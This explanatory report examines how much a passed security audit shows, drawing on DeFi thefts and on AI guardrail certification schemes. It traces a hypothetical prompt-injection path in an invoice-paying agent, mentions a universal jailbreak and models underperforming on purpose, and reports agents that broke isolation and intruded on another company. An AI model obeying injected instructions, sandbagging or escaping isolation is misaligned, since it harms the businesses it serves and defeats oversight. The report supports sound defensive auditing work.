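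The 46 attacks outside the audits caused about $681 million of the $721 million lost at these 68 projects, or 94.4%. Two thefts, $292 million from Kelp DAO and $285 million from Drift, made up most of that. Without them, the share drops to 72.1%, not far above these attacks' share of incidents, so the remaining attacks outside the audits cost only somewhat more on average than those inside.

The attacks took different routes. The one on Taiko Bridge involved a signing key held off the blockchain, and the one on Polymarket involved a third party's script on the website. At Resolv, the attackers went from GitHub, where programmers store code, through cloud systems to gain the authority to create new tokens.

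The classification is rough. Only one person classified each incident, and an incident counts as inside an audit if the affected code fell within the stated scope, even where nobody could confirm that the auditor reviewed that exact version. Some of the 20 incidents may therefore involve code that developers changed after the audit.

### Why the incident counts do not measure coverage

The 20 inside cases out of the 66 settled ones don't show that coverage, the c in the likelihood-ratio formula, is about 30%, because the list contains only attacks that succeeded. A good audit removes flaws from inside its scope, so the better the auditors are, the fewer attacks succeed there and the smaller their coverage appears.

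The size of this effect is easy to work out under two simplifying assumptions: developers repair everything the auditors find, and attackers are equally likely to use any flaw that is left. A share c(1 − s) of the serious flaws then survives inside the scope, where s is the auditors' sensitivity, and a share 1 − c survives outside it. If x is the share of attacks that fall inside,

x = c(1 − s) / (1 − cs), so c = x / (1 − s(1 − x)).

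With x at 30%, audits cover 30% of the places where a flaw could lie if auditors find none of the flaws within their scope, 52% if they find 60% of them, and 81% if they find 90%. The same record is therefore consistent with very different levels of coverage. Neither assumption is quite true. Feng and colleagues found that some developers left reported flaws unrepaired, and thieves prefer the flaws that yield the most money.

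The study is still useful to someone who already knows that a system passed an audit. Most later attacks exploited something the auditors hadn't covered, whether because they covered little or because they got the flaws fixed in what they did cover, so the next place to look is whatever the audit left out.

Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, ran five automated tools on contracts from 127 real attacks. Only 32 of the attacks used a type of flaw that the tools could detect, so coverage (c) was 25%. The tools caught 11 of those 32, a sensitivity (s) of 34%, and all 11 were versions of the repeated withdrawal that emptied The DAO. Together, these figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so a clean result from all five tools would have given a depositor almost no evidence that a contract was safe.

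These figures also come only from successful attacks, and developers may have used the same tools beforehand to remove other flaws. They describe tools from a few years ago, before AI models became good at this work.

### What auditors report and what thieves use

Beyer compared 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms with the causes of 218 thefts. Stolen private keys, which let whoever holds them authorise transactions, caused 24.4% of the losses, and phishing and similar deception caused another 19.5%, but neither made up more than a negligible share of the findings. Logic errors, poor code quality and unchecked inputs made up almost 38% of the findings but caused only about 4% of the losses.

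An auditor who reads a contract's source code can't see where the company keeps its keys or who might be tricked into using them. Losses from logic errors may be low partly because of audits, if developers fixed the errors before a thief found them. But about 60% of all findings were low severity or purely informational, and many of those would never have cost anyone money.

The 44% also depends heavily on the Bybit theft, without which it falls to about 31%. The attackers tricked the people who approved the exchange's transfers into approving a disguised change to the contract that guarded its reserves. Auditors had examined that contract, but nobody had audited the interface used to approve changes to it. The Drift theft was similar. According to BlockSec, a security firm, the attacker got two of five authorised signers to sign harmful transactions in advance, probably without understanding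 them, and used the signatures to take administrative control.

Hacken, which sells security services, reports an even more lopsided split for the second quarter of 2026, with compromised keys, signers and infrastructure accounting for 88.3% of the $764 million stolen. This only weakly confirms Gattermayer and colleagues' result, because Kelp DAO and Drift dominate both sets of figures. Hacken also found that flaws in contract code caused 44 of the 67 incidents but only about 11% of the losses. A company that fears one ruinous theft should therefore ask first about keys and approvals, but there is good reason to care about the code if the worry is frequent smaller losses.

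### Kelp DAO: a theft with no flaw in the contract

Kelp DAO issues a token called rsETH on several blockchains. When a user moves tokens to Ethereum, a contract there releases them once it receives a signed message confirming that the user has given them up on the other chain. The contract cannot read the other chain, so the message comes from a verifier, a service that reads that chain through a set of servers. Kelp used a messaging system from LayerZero Labs, which lets each customer choose how many verifiers must agree. Kelp required only one, run by LayerZero.

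LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to 6 March 2026, when an attacker persuaded a LayerZero developer to download a code repository containing malware. The malware stole the keys to the developer's login sessions, and from 30 March the attacker used them to explore the company's cloud systems. In the last two days before the theft, the attacker altered two of the servers that the verifier read from. Those servers then sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

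At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attacker flooded the outside servers that the verifier also used, leaving it with only the two altered servers. About an hour later, the verifier signed a message about a transfer that never happened, and Kelp's contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike attributed the attack to North Korea.

The attacker never obtained the verifier's signing keys. The signature was genuine and the contract checked it correctly, so an auditor could have read every line of that contract and found nothing wrong. OpenZeppelin, an audit firm, notes that a contract audit does not typically examine how a client has configured another company's product, or what happens if someone compromises the servers behind it. OpenZeppelin sells the continuous reviews it recommends as the remedy, but its description of what audits leave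 out agrees with Beyer's.

The two companies blame each other for the setting. LayerZero writes that Kelp had required two verifiers and then switched to one. If so, a review of the earlier configuration would have described a safer system than the one the attacker exploited. Kelp replied that the single verifier was LayerZero's default, that a LayerZero employee had approved it, and that about 47% of active applications on the system used it, yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. LayerZero later conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, and it now refuses to do so.

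Whoever is right, each company could have had a clean audit of its own code while nobody had examined the connection between them. Pausing the contracts did work as a safeguard. Kelp had done so by the time the verifier signed two more forged transfers, worth over $100 million in total, and both failed.

### Euler and yETH: flaws in code that auditors had read

Euler Finance, a lending protocol, lost $197 million in March 2023. An update called eIP-14 had added a function that let users donate part of their deposit to the protocol's reserves. BlockSec's *DeFi Exploit Analysis* (2023) traces the loss to that function, which did not check whether users could still cover their debts after donating.

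The attacker took out a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction, and used it to build up a large deposit and a large debt at Euler. The attacker then donated enough of the deposit to make the account insolvent. Euler sold the collateral of insolvent accounts at a discount to anyone who took over the debt, so the attacker bought the collateral, withdrew the money, repaid the loan and kept the rest. CryptoPotato reports that the flaw had been live for eight months.

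Euler had six auditors, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*, but one of them, Omniscia, wrote in its post-mortem that the flawed feature had been outside all of its own audits. Another firm, Sherlock, had reviewed the update and took responsibility for missing the flaw. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports the resulting payment. Two independent passes multiply the odds that a system is sound only if both examiners checked the part in question, so a buyer who counted six passes for Euler would have been badly misled.

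Beyer groups Euler with cases where the flawed code came after the audit, was outside its scope, or involved a path the reviewers had not fully worked through. Given Sherlock's admission, only the last description seems to fit Euler, and in the formula that is a failure of sensitivity.

Yearn Finance's yETH token pool appears to be another such case. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Yearn yETH Smart Contracts* (2023) lists no critical or high-severity flaws and concludes that the code provides "a high level of security". Twenty-nine months later, an attacker took over $9 million from the pool. BlockSec's *#5 Yearn Finance Incident* attributes the theft to unsafe arithmetic in the function that calculates the token supply and to start-up code that remained usable after launch. The auditors had examined the supply calculation and noted an inefficiency in it. If the pool was running the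 version they reviewed, they read the faulty function and missed the flaw. They had warned Yearn that no audit finds everything and urged it to test the system much more.

A scope can also include code but exclude some kinds of attack on it, which a list of files would not reveal. Gattermayer and colleagues count the $4.13 million theft from Makina Finance in January 2026 as inside scope, because ChainSecurity had reviewed exactly the affected code. But Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026) reports that another reviewer, Cantina, excluded certain losses from manipulated prices in its scope document, and that the attacker used this method.

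### Tracing the path from instruction to harm

The buyer of a guardrail can check what an audit covered by drawing the path from an attacker's instruction to the harm and marking the parts the auditor examined. The table does this for the invoice agent and a hidden instruction to pay a fraudster.

| Step on the path | How the safeguard could fail | What the audit report should identify |
|---|---|---|
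| The invoice arrives | The filter misses the instruction or cannot read images | The filter's version, its blocking threshold and the file types tested |
| The model reads the invoice | The model follows the instruction | The model version, the full system prompt and any stored memory |
| The agent calls a tool | A second tool reaches the same bank account | Every tool and connection that the agent can use |
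| Permission rules check the request | The agent can add new accounts to the approved list | The actual rules and who can change them |
| An employee approves the payment | The screen shows the supplier's name but not the account number | Which payments need approval and what the employee sees |
| The bank connection sends the money | Someone steals the credential and pays without using the agent | Where the company stores the credential and what it permits |

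Each row is marked "examined", "not examined" or "unclear", and "examined" should mean that the audit covered the version the buyer will run. A standard such as AIUC-1 has its own rules about scope, but the buyer is the one who knows which harm would be ruinous.

Because a serious flaw is more likely to lie in some rows than in others, the buyer has to estimate c by weighting the marked rows by risk instead of counting them. Suppose the buyer judges that the examined rows hold half of the risk. Passing even a perfect audit of those rows would then only double the odds that the safeguard is sound, raising an initial 50% chance to 67% and an initial 20% to 33%. The buyer would usually gain more from having someone examine the missing rows than from hiring a better auditor for the same ones.

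One part can sometimes make up for gaps elsewhere. If the bank itself refuses any payment over $10,000, and an auditor has confirmed that there is no other route to the money, then flaws in the filter or the model cannot cause a larger single payment. Coverage for that harm may be nearly complete. The cap does much less against fifty payments of $9,000, so the buyer has to name the harm before judging the coverage.

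It also helps to draw a path that starts somewhere other than an invoice, such as with an employee of the guardrail vendor whose account can change the filter's settings for every customer. The Kelp DAO attacker similarly started with a developer at a supplier. Isolation belongs on the drawing too, because it is a safeguard that can fail. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and broken into another company's systems in July.

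An auditor's assumptions also reveal gaps in an audit's coverage. ChainSecurity's report on yETH states that the auditors assumed that the managers were fully trustworthy, that the outside sources of exchange rates were accurate and that Yearn would set the contracts up correctly. Such assumptions are ordinary practice, but the auditors did not check them, so the buyer should mark each one "not examined" as well.

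### Why a pass loses value with time

A system can move outside the scope of its audits even while auditors are working on it. In November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a protocol for exchanging tokens, by exploiting a rounding error. The program always rounded down when it applied an exchange rate. At a rate of about 1.058, 17 of the smallest units should become 17.99, but the program cut this to 17 and lost the whole adjustment. The error is negligible in a normal trade. The attackers first reduced the pools' balances to tiny amounts, which made the error large, and then repeated the trade many times.

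Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, explain how their firm audited Balancer twice in 2021 without covering the rounding flaw that attackers later exploited. According to a comment in the code, the rounding caused no error unless a later contract replaced a certain function. None of the contracts in the firm's scope replaced it. During the second audit, Balancer's developers added a contract that did, and ten days after that audit ended they added the type of contract that the attackers mainly drained.

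A second firm, Trail of Bits, recounts in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that its auditors reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021. They could not tell whether anyone could exploit it, so they rated it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the agreed scope excluded the library of mathematical functions that contained the problem. Brener and colleagues count four audit firms that reviewed Balancer, each with a different scope.

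Attackers had meanwhile become better at exploiting such errors. Trail of Bits writes that in 2021 few people in the industry considered rounding a serious risk. A rounding flaw then emptied Hundred Finance in 2023, and the same flaw led to one of the largest thefts of 2024, at Sonne Finance. Trail of Bits rated the arithmetic of one of Balancer's pool types "Moderate" in 2021, but says it would now rate any code without a thorough approach to rounding "Weak", so the same code would get a lower rating today even if it hadn't changed.

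For the 20 inside-scope victims in Gattermayer and colleagues' data, the closest relevant audit was a median of 18 months old at the time of the attack, with a range of 3 to 56 months. Only three audits were less than six months old. This does not show that old audits fail more often, because nobody recorded the age of the audits at protocols that escaped attack, and the typical audit of a running protocol might also be 18 months old.

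The figure is still somewhat surprising, because most hacks come soon after launch. Attackers in 2026 may be returning to old code that earlier attackers passed over, but 20 incidents are too few to tell.

In a December 2025 study by Anthropic, AI models wrote working attacks for about half of 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited in earlier years. The models also found two new flaws in a search of 2,849 recently launched contracts. On EVMbench, a test that OpenAI helped build from flaws found in past audits, the share of flaws that OpenAI's models could exploit rose from about a third to about 70% in roughly half a year. Much stronger models have come out since.

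When searching for flaws takes little effort, systems that were safe mainly because nobody bothered with them are at risk. zkSecurity, an audit firm, describes this in zero-knowledge systems, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Few attackers understood these systems, and they often held less money than large contracts did. The first two known attacks on live zero-knowledge systems happened in 2026, because a set-up step had not been finished correctly. Audits usually exclude that step, although an AI given a very simple prompt detects the mistake.

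Attackers exploited only a tiny share of the flagged contracts in Perez and Livshits's study. That share could rise sharply if trying each contract costs almost nothing, so exploit rates from before 2026 may understate future risk. Auditors can use the same models, which makes it more reasonable for a buyer to ask for a new audit after each important change.

Frequent updates to an AI guardrail may reduce the value of a passing result faster than attackers' progress does. Suppose an audit leaves the buyer 91% confident that a guardrail is sound, and each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. After 18 updates, the buyer should be only about 63% confident, even if attackers have learned nothing. The 2% figure is illustrative, and a vendor that re-examines each update could reasonably claim a smaller loss.

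A pass can also lose value when something the auditor took for granted turns out to be wrong. An auditor of the invoice agent's bank connection, for example, would normally assume that standard cryptography works. If researchers later found a weakness in one of the cryptographic methods the connection uses, the audit would be worth less even though nobody had changed the connection. The buyer should ask the vendor which methods it uses and how quickly it could replace them.

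## What current AI audits and certificates examine

A buyer needs facts from the audit report to mark a part of the path "examined", and a well-written conclusion contains several of them. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit, which says that in a three-week evaluation using API access, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An API is the connection through which customers' software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs, so these auditors worked mainly from what a customer could see. The reader has to judge how good their search for evidence was. Because the conclusion covers only reliable help with novel attacks, a system that helps with old attacks, or with a new one every tenth time, could still get it.

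### Reading an audit report

The table lists what to look for in a report on the invoice agent, and which part of the likelihood-ratio formula each item affects.

| Item | What the report should state | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The product, its version, its settings and the tools it can use | Coverage (c) |
| Criteria | The standard or claim the auditors checked, and what they counted as a serious failure | What "pass" means |
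| Access | Whether the auditors had only the API or also saw logs, settings and staff | Sensitivity (s) |
| Time | The dates of the work and the number of days the auditors spent on it | Sensitivity (s) |
| Methods | Who wrote the attacks, whether they adapted them, and how they graded the results | Sensitivity (s) |
| Exclusions | The parts, harms and kinds of attack that the auditors left out | Coverage (c) |
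| Control of the text | Who could edit the report, delay it or stop its publication | Withheld-finding rate (f) |

Readers tend to skip the criteria an auditor used. If the auditor checked only whether the vendor followed its own testing policy, a vendor whose policy requires ten test invoices a year can get a clean report. The wording of the opinion also matters, because it reflects the level of assurance. When accountants give limited assurance, they typically write that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion and requires much more evidence.

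An audit report may not mention that the company refused to show the auditor something. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against the company, as financial auditors already do. A buyer can ask the vendor for a list of everything the auditor requested and didn't get.

The hardest thing to find out is who controls the text of the audit report. AI developers usually give outsiders non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and keep real secrets out of the public version, but the auditor would control the conclusions and the company's board would get the full report. A published pass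 is weaker evidence if the auditor could not have published a failing result, so a buyer should ask whether it could have.

Companies also often get a chance to fix problems before the report appears. That is good for users, but the report should state whether the auditor tested the repaired version or relied on the company's claim that it had fixed the problems.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell a quick check from a deep one. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies that build the most capable AI systems, because a favourable finding about one product can be true and still mislead. The company may have built a version with weaker guardrails for one large customer, or it may protect its public API well but its model files badly, so that a thief could copy the files and run the model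 without guardrails.

The costs below are the proposal's own rough estimates, and the last column gives its January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
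| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditors send inputs to several versions of a system through the API. They can switch its filters on and off, and can see the model's chain of thought and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They also get some internal documents, an organisation chart and interviews with a few key staff. With this access, they can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures, and glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. They don't have enough access to find abilities that only a skilled tester could bring out, or to tell whether staff do what the documents say. They take most of the company's statements at face value. By the standards of some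 other professions, this would not count as an audit.

AAL-2 auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They see part of the model's internals, samples of the logs from training and testing, records of decisions, and information on past incidents. They can also test the model with every safeguard removed. They repeat some of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, and interview staff in several departments about how decisions are really made. They also check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results. The auditors assume that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

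AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditors have full access to every model, may examine any system or decision, and monitor the company continuously for years. Someone other than the company pays them. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose most concealment, but they write that a party who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

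AAL-4 is designed for that sceptic and borrows from arms-control treaty verification. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies inspect sites without warning, and tamper-evident logs record what the computing hardware does. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. Even then, the auditors could miss an entirely new way of cheating.

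The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It doesn't recommend the higher levels yet because they depend on tools that don't work at full scale. To show that a company has no secret models, for instance, auditors would have to account for nearly all of its computing power. They would also need a way to examine valuable model files without any risk of leaking them. The non-profit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

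Brundage and colleagues recommend the two lower levels because they are feasible, but neither would reliably catch a company that lies. Their ranking of the levels is plausible but rests on reasoning about what each kind of access makes possible. Researchers could measure how much more an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit by planting flaws in a system as positive controls. The proposal's many authors also include staff of organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, which would get work if companies adopted it.

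### Testing from outside and looking inside

A successful attack is convincing evidence that a safeguard failed, however little access the attacker had. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and nobody needed OpenAI's internal records to see that the safeguards had failed. If the Institute had found nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the safeguards could have been strong, or the testers could have had too little time or chosen the wrong attacks.

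In the same evaluation, the Institute could not check how well OpenAI's updated safeguards held up, and more attacks on the old version could not have fixed this. A thorough audit needs both access to the deployment records, to find out which safeguards customers were getting, and further attacks, to test how well those safeguards worked.

Suppose the invoice agent's filter skips invoices from long-standing suppliers to save time. An outside tester who sends 1,000 fraudulent invoices from a new address may see the filter block every one and miss the exemption, which an auditor who can read the settings would find in a minute. Or suppose the accounts department switches the filter off at the end of each month because it delays payments. An auditor who visits on the tenth will see nothing wrong in the settings. They may find the habit in the logs if they ask for the right week, but the quickest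 way to learn about it is to ask the person who switches the filter off.

An auditor who can switch the filter off can run the same attacks with and without it to see how much of the protection comes from the filter. At AAL-2, auditors can also examine the model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

When a company hosts an audit, its engineers may be able to watch the auditor's attacks arrive and block those particular attacks before the final count. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend testing environments that the company can neither observe nor influence, like the ones regulators operate for vehicle emissions. A buyer can ask a guardrail vendor whether its staff could see the inputs during the test.

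### SOC 2 and ISO 42001

Buyers of an ordinary business agent will seldom see an audit at any of the four levels. They are more likely to see a SOC 2 report, an ISO 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate, which differ in what the assessors look at.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | Who sets the rules | A problem it could reveal | A problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over its systems and data | The AICPA, the American accountants' institute | Former employees can still log in | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice |
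| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The international standards body ISO | Nobody has to review the risks of an update | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice |
| AIUC-1 | One or more named agents and the controls around them | AIUC, a start-up | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a test invoice | Another agent from the same vendor obeys it |

SOC 2 is an attestation in the accountants' sense. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* lists its subjects as the security, availability and processing integrity of the systems a service company uses to handle its customers' data, and the confidentiality and privacy of that data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For the invoice agent, a Type 2 report could be good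 evidence about who can reach the stored bank credential, which matters because stolen keys and credentials caused a large share of DeFi losses. But the report would provide almost no evidence of how the agent responds to a malicious invoice.

ISO 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Sensiba, an accounting firm that issues these certificates, describes the standard as a framework for managing risks and opportunities throughout an AI system's life. A vendor could follow an excellent procedure for reviewing risks and still decide to accept a failure rate that its customer would find intolerable.

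### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 comes closest to answering a guardrail buyer's question, because its testers attack the agent. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC launched the scheme in 2025. It runs technical tests every quarter, and an AIUC-accredited auditor reviews the evidence once a year.

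According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, AIUC's own team helps applicants close gaps in their policies and technology before AIUC tests their agents. The tests cover risks including prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented facts and harmful output. Much of the final audit concerns paperwork. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, published by BSI, describes BSI's part as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

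Help with fixing gaps probably makes agents safer. But if the people who give it know the test scenarios, the vendor may fix only the problems the test covers, and the agent will then do better in the test than in use. A buyer should ask whether the scenarios were new to everyone who had worked on the fixes.

The kind of evidence also varies between controls. Zeltser warns that in the safety and society domains, which involve more judgement, documents alone can satisfy a requirement. A certificate can therefore include controls that someone only described alongside ones that someone attacked, so the buyer has to ask which are which.

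The quarterly tests are a strength, since an agent can change a good deal in a year. If it is updated monthly and each update has the 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw used earlier, the chance that it has acquired one is about 6% after three months and 22% after twelve. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask what happens to the certificate when an agent does badly in one of those tests.

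Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agents to submit, and which tools, data flows and setting the assessment covers. The invoice agent's vendor could submit a version that reads invoices and drafts payments, then sell a version that also sends the payments. The certificate would be accurate only for the first version, but both would have the same name in the brochure.

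KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm with an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. In the announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani praises KPMG for putting its own agent through independent adversarial testing. To judge a pass like this, a customer needs to know which agent the testers attacked, how many attacks they made and what they counted as a serious failure. If an agent withstood 600 independent attacks without a serious failure, the rule of three would give a ceiling of about one serious failure in 200 similar attacks. That would be useful evidence about that agent but not about the company's other agents.

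On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

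Combining a SOC 2 report with an AIUC-1 certificate makes sense because a thief can reach the invoice agent's bank account by fooling the agent or by stealing the credential, and each scheme is stronger on one of those routes. But calling the combination "comprehensive" is a large claim. A SOC 2 report covers a system whose boundaries the company's managers describe, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent that the vendor chose. Both may leave out the connection between the system and the agent, and the thief in the Kelp DAO case exploited a connection of that kind. A buyer who gets both documents should check that they cover the same product and overlapping dates.

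SOC 2 reports issued over the next few years may not all use the same criteria, because the AICPA has proposed a new version and is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### The White House accord and the law

The most prominent promise of AI audits is the accord that President Trump signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September 2026. In early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan lists from a White House statement.

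| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

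The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*) notes that it has no penalties for missing a date. It also sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep the promise as listed by signing a contract on 31 December, whether for three weeks of testing through an API or for a two-year examination with access to everything.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors should be in place a month before the companies must have minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor who starts on time may at first have to use other criteria or help the company set its standards. Helping to set the standards would make the auditor less independent when checking compliance with them.

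If the auditors start in January and Brundage and colleagues' estimates of audit length are about right, the first AAL-1 reports could appear between late January and the spring of 2027, and AAL-2 reports would take longer. An announcement in early January that a company "has an external auditor" will therefore be evidence that the company hired one, but not yet evidence about any safeguard.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to describe publicly how they use outside assessors, but as signed it does not require them to hire any. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and suggestions from industry. Much of what people call AI audit law is still a proposal, so a vendor that says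 its audit "meets regulatory requirements" should be able to name the law and the section.

### Whether early audits help or mislead

People who favour starting now with imperfect audits argue that auditors need practice, that companies need to find out which records they should have kept, and that the two sides have to work out contracts that protect secrets without hiding bad news. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 is limited but consider it meaningfully better than a company's assessment of itself. Zeltser, who has followed security certifications through several generations, expects each new one to settle into an appropriate role over several cycles as buyers learn what to ask. An early audit can also lead to repairs, which protect users even if they learn little from the certificate.

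*The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, calls current AI assurance "pre-professional". It argues that real verification needs an outside examiner who can see the underlying records, a standard that the examined company did not set, and consequences for a wrong opinion. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees value in outside assessment but says it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

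A buyer who misunderstands what an audit covered can become much too confident in a safeguard. Suppose a short audit covers half of the places where a serious flaw could lie, and the auditor finds and reports 60% of the flaws there. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so a pass should raise a buyer's confidence that the safeguard is sound from 50% to 59%. A buyer who thinks the certificate reflects a complete examination that catches 90% of flaws will be 91% confident instead. If that buyer then removes the cap on payments to new accounts, the company will be less safe than it was before the audit.

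Early audits of smart contracts built auditing capacity, since many new firms entered the market. But Landsman and colleagues' matched-pair comparison suggests that having more auditors doesn't guarantee a large drop in hacks.

Early AI audits seem worth doing, but they offer little reassurance, and the danger comes from certificates that hide this. Much of that danger would disappear if every certificate stated its assurance level and exclusions on the front page. Brundage and colleagues would also have each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Under that rule, a vendor who replaced the model behind the invoice agent a week after the audit would have to stop advertising the pass until someone had examined the new version.

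## Who pays the auditor and what a false pass costs

An auditor may find a serious flaw and issue the pass anyway, and a certificate that lapses when the product changes doesn't prevent this. Auditors usually have a commercial reason to do it, because the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whom to hire next time. Suppose an auditor finds that the invoice agent obeys hidden instructions in scanned invoices. The vendor says few customers send scans and asks the auditor to record the problem as a minor observation. The auditor can refuse, but may then lose the account to a competitor who would agree.

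The withheld-finding rate, f, measures how often auditors give in and leave out a serious flaw they found. It has a large effect on how much a pass should raise a buyer's confidence. If an audit covers everything (c = 1), finds 90% of serious flaws (s = 0.9) and reports all of them (f = 0), the likelihood ratio is 10. If the auditor withholds 30% of the findings, the ratio falls to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 2.7. A buyer who was 50% confident before the audit that the safeguard was sound should then be 73% confident, instead of 91%. Even if the auditor finds every flaw, the ratio is at most 1/f, which is 3.3 when f is 0.3.

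A vendor can also get an undeserved pass from an honest auditor. It could agree on a scope that leaves out scanned invoices, which lowers c, or pay for three days of testing when the job needs three weeks, which lowers s. Every sentence in the report could still be true. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake such a narrow audit's findings for a broader endorsement. Requiring audits by law doesn't solve the problem if the law allows a narrow scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

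### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

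The system's formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

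The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which differed from the old one in several ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
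- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. The first three rows of the table come from the published estimates. The last two follow from those estimates if auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

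| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Excess in the auditors' figure | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliance | about 65% | about 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a compliant reading | about 1.5 | about 7 |

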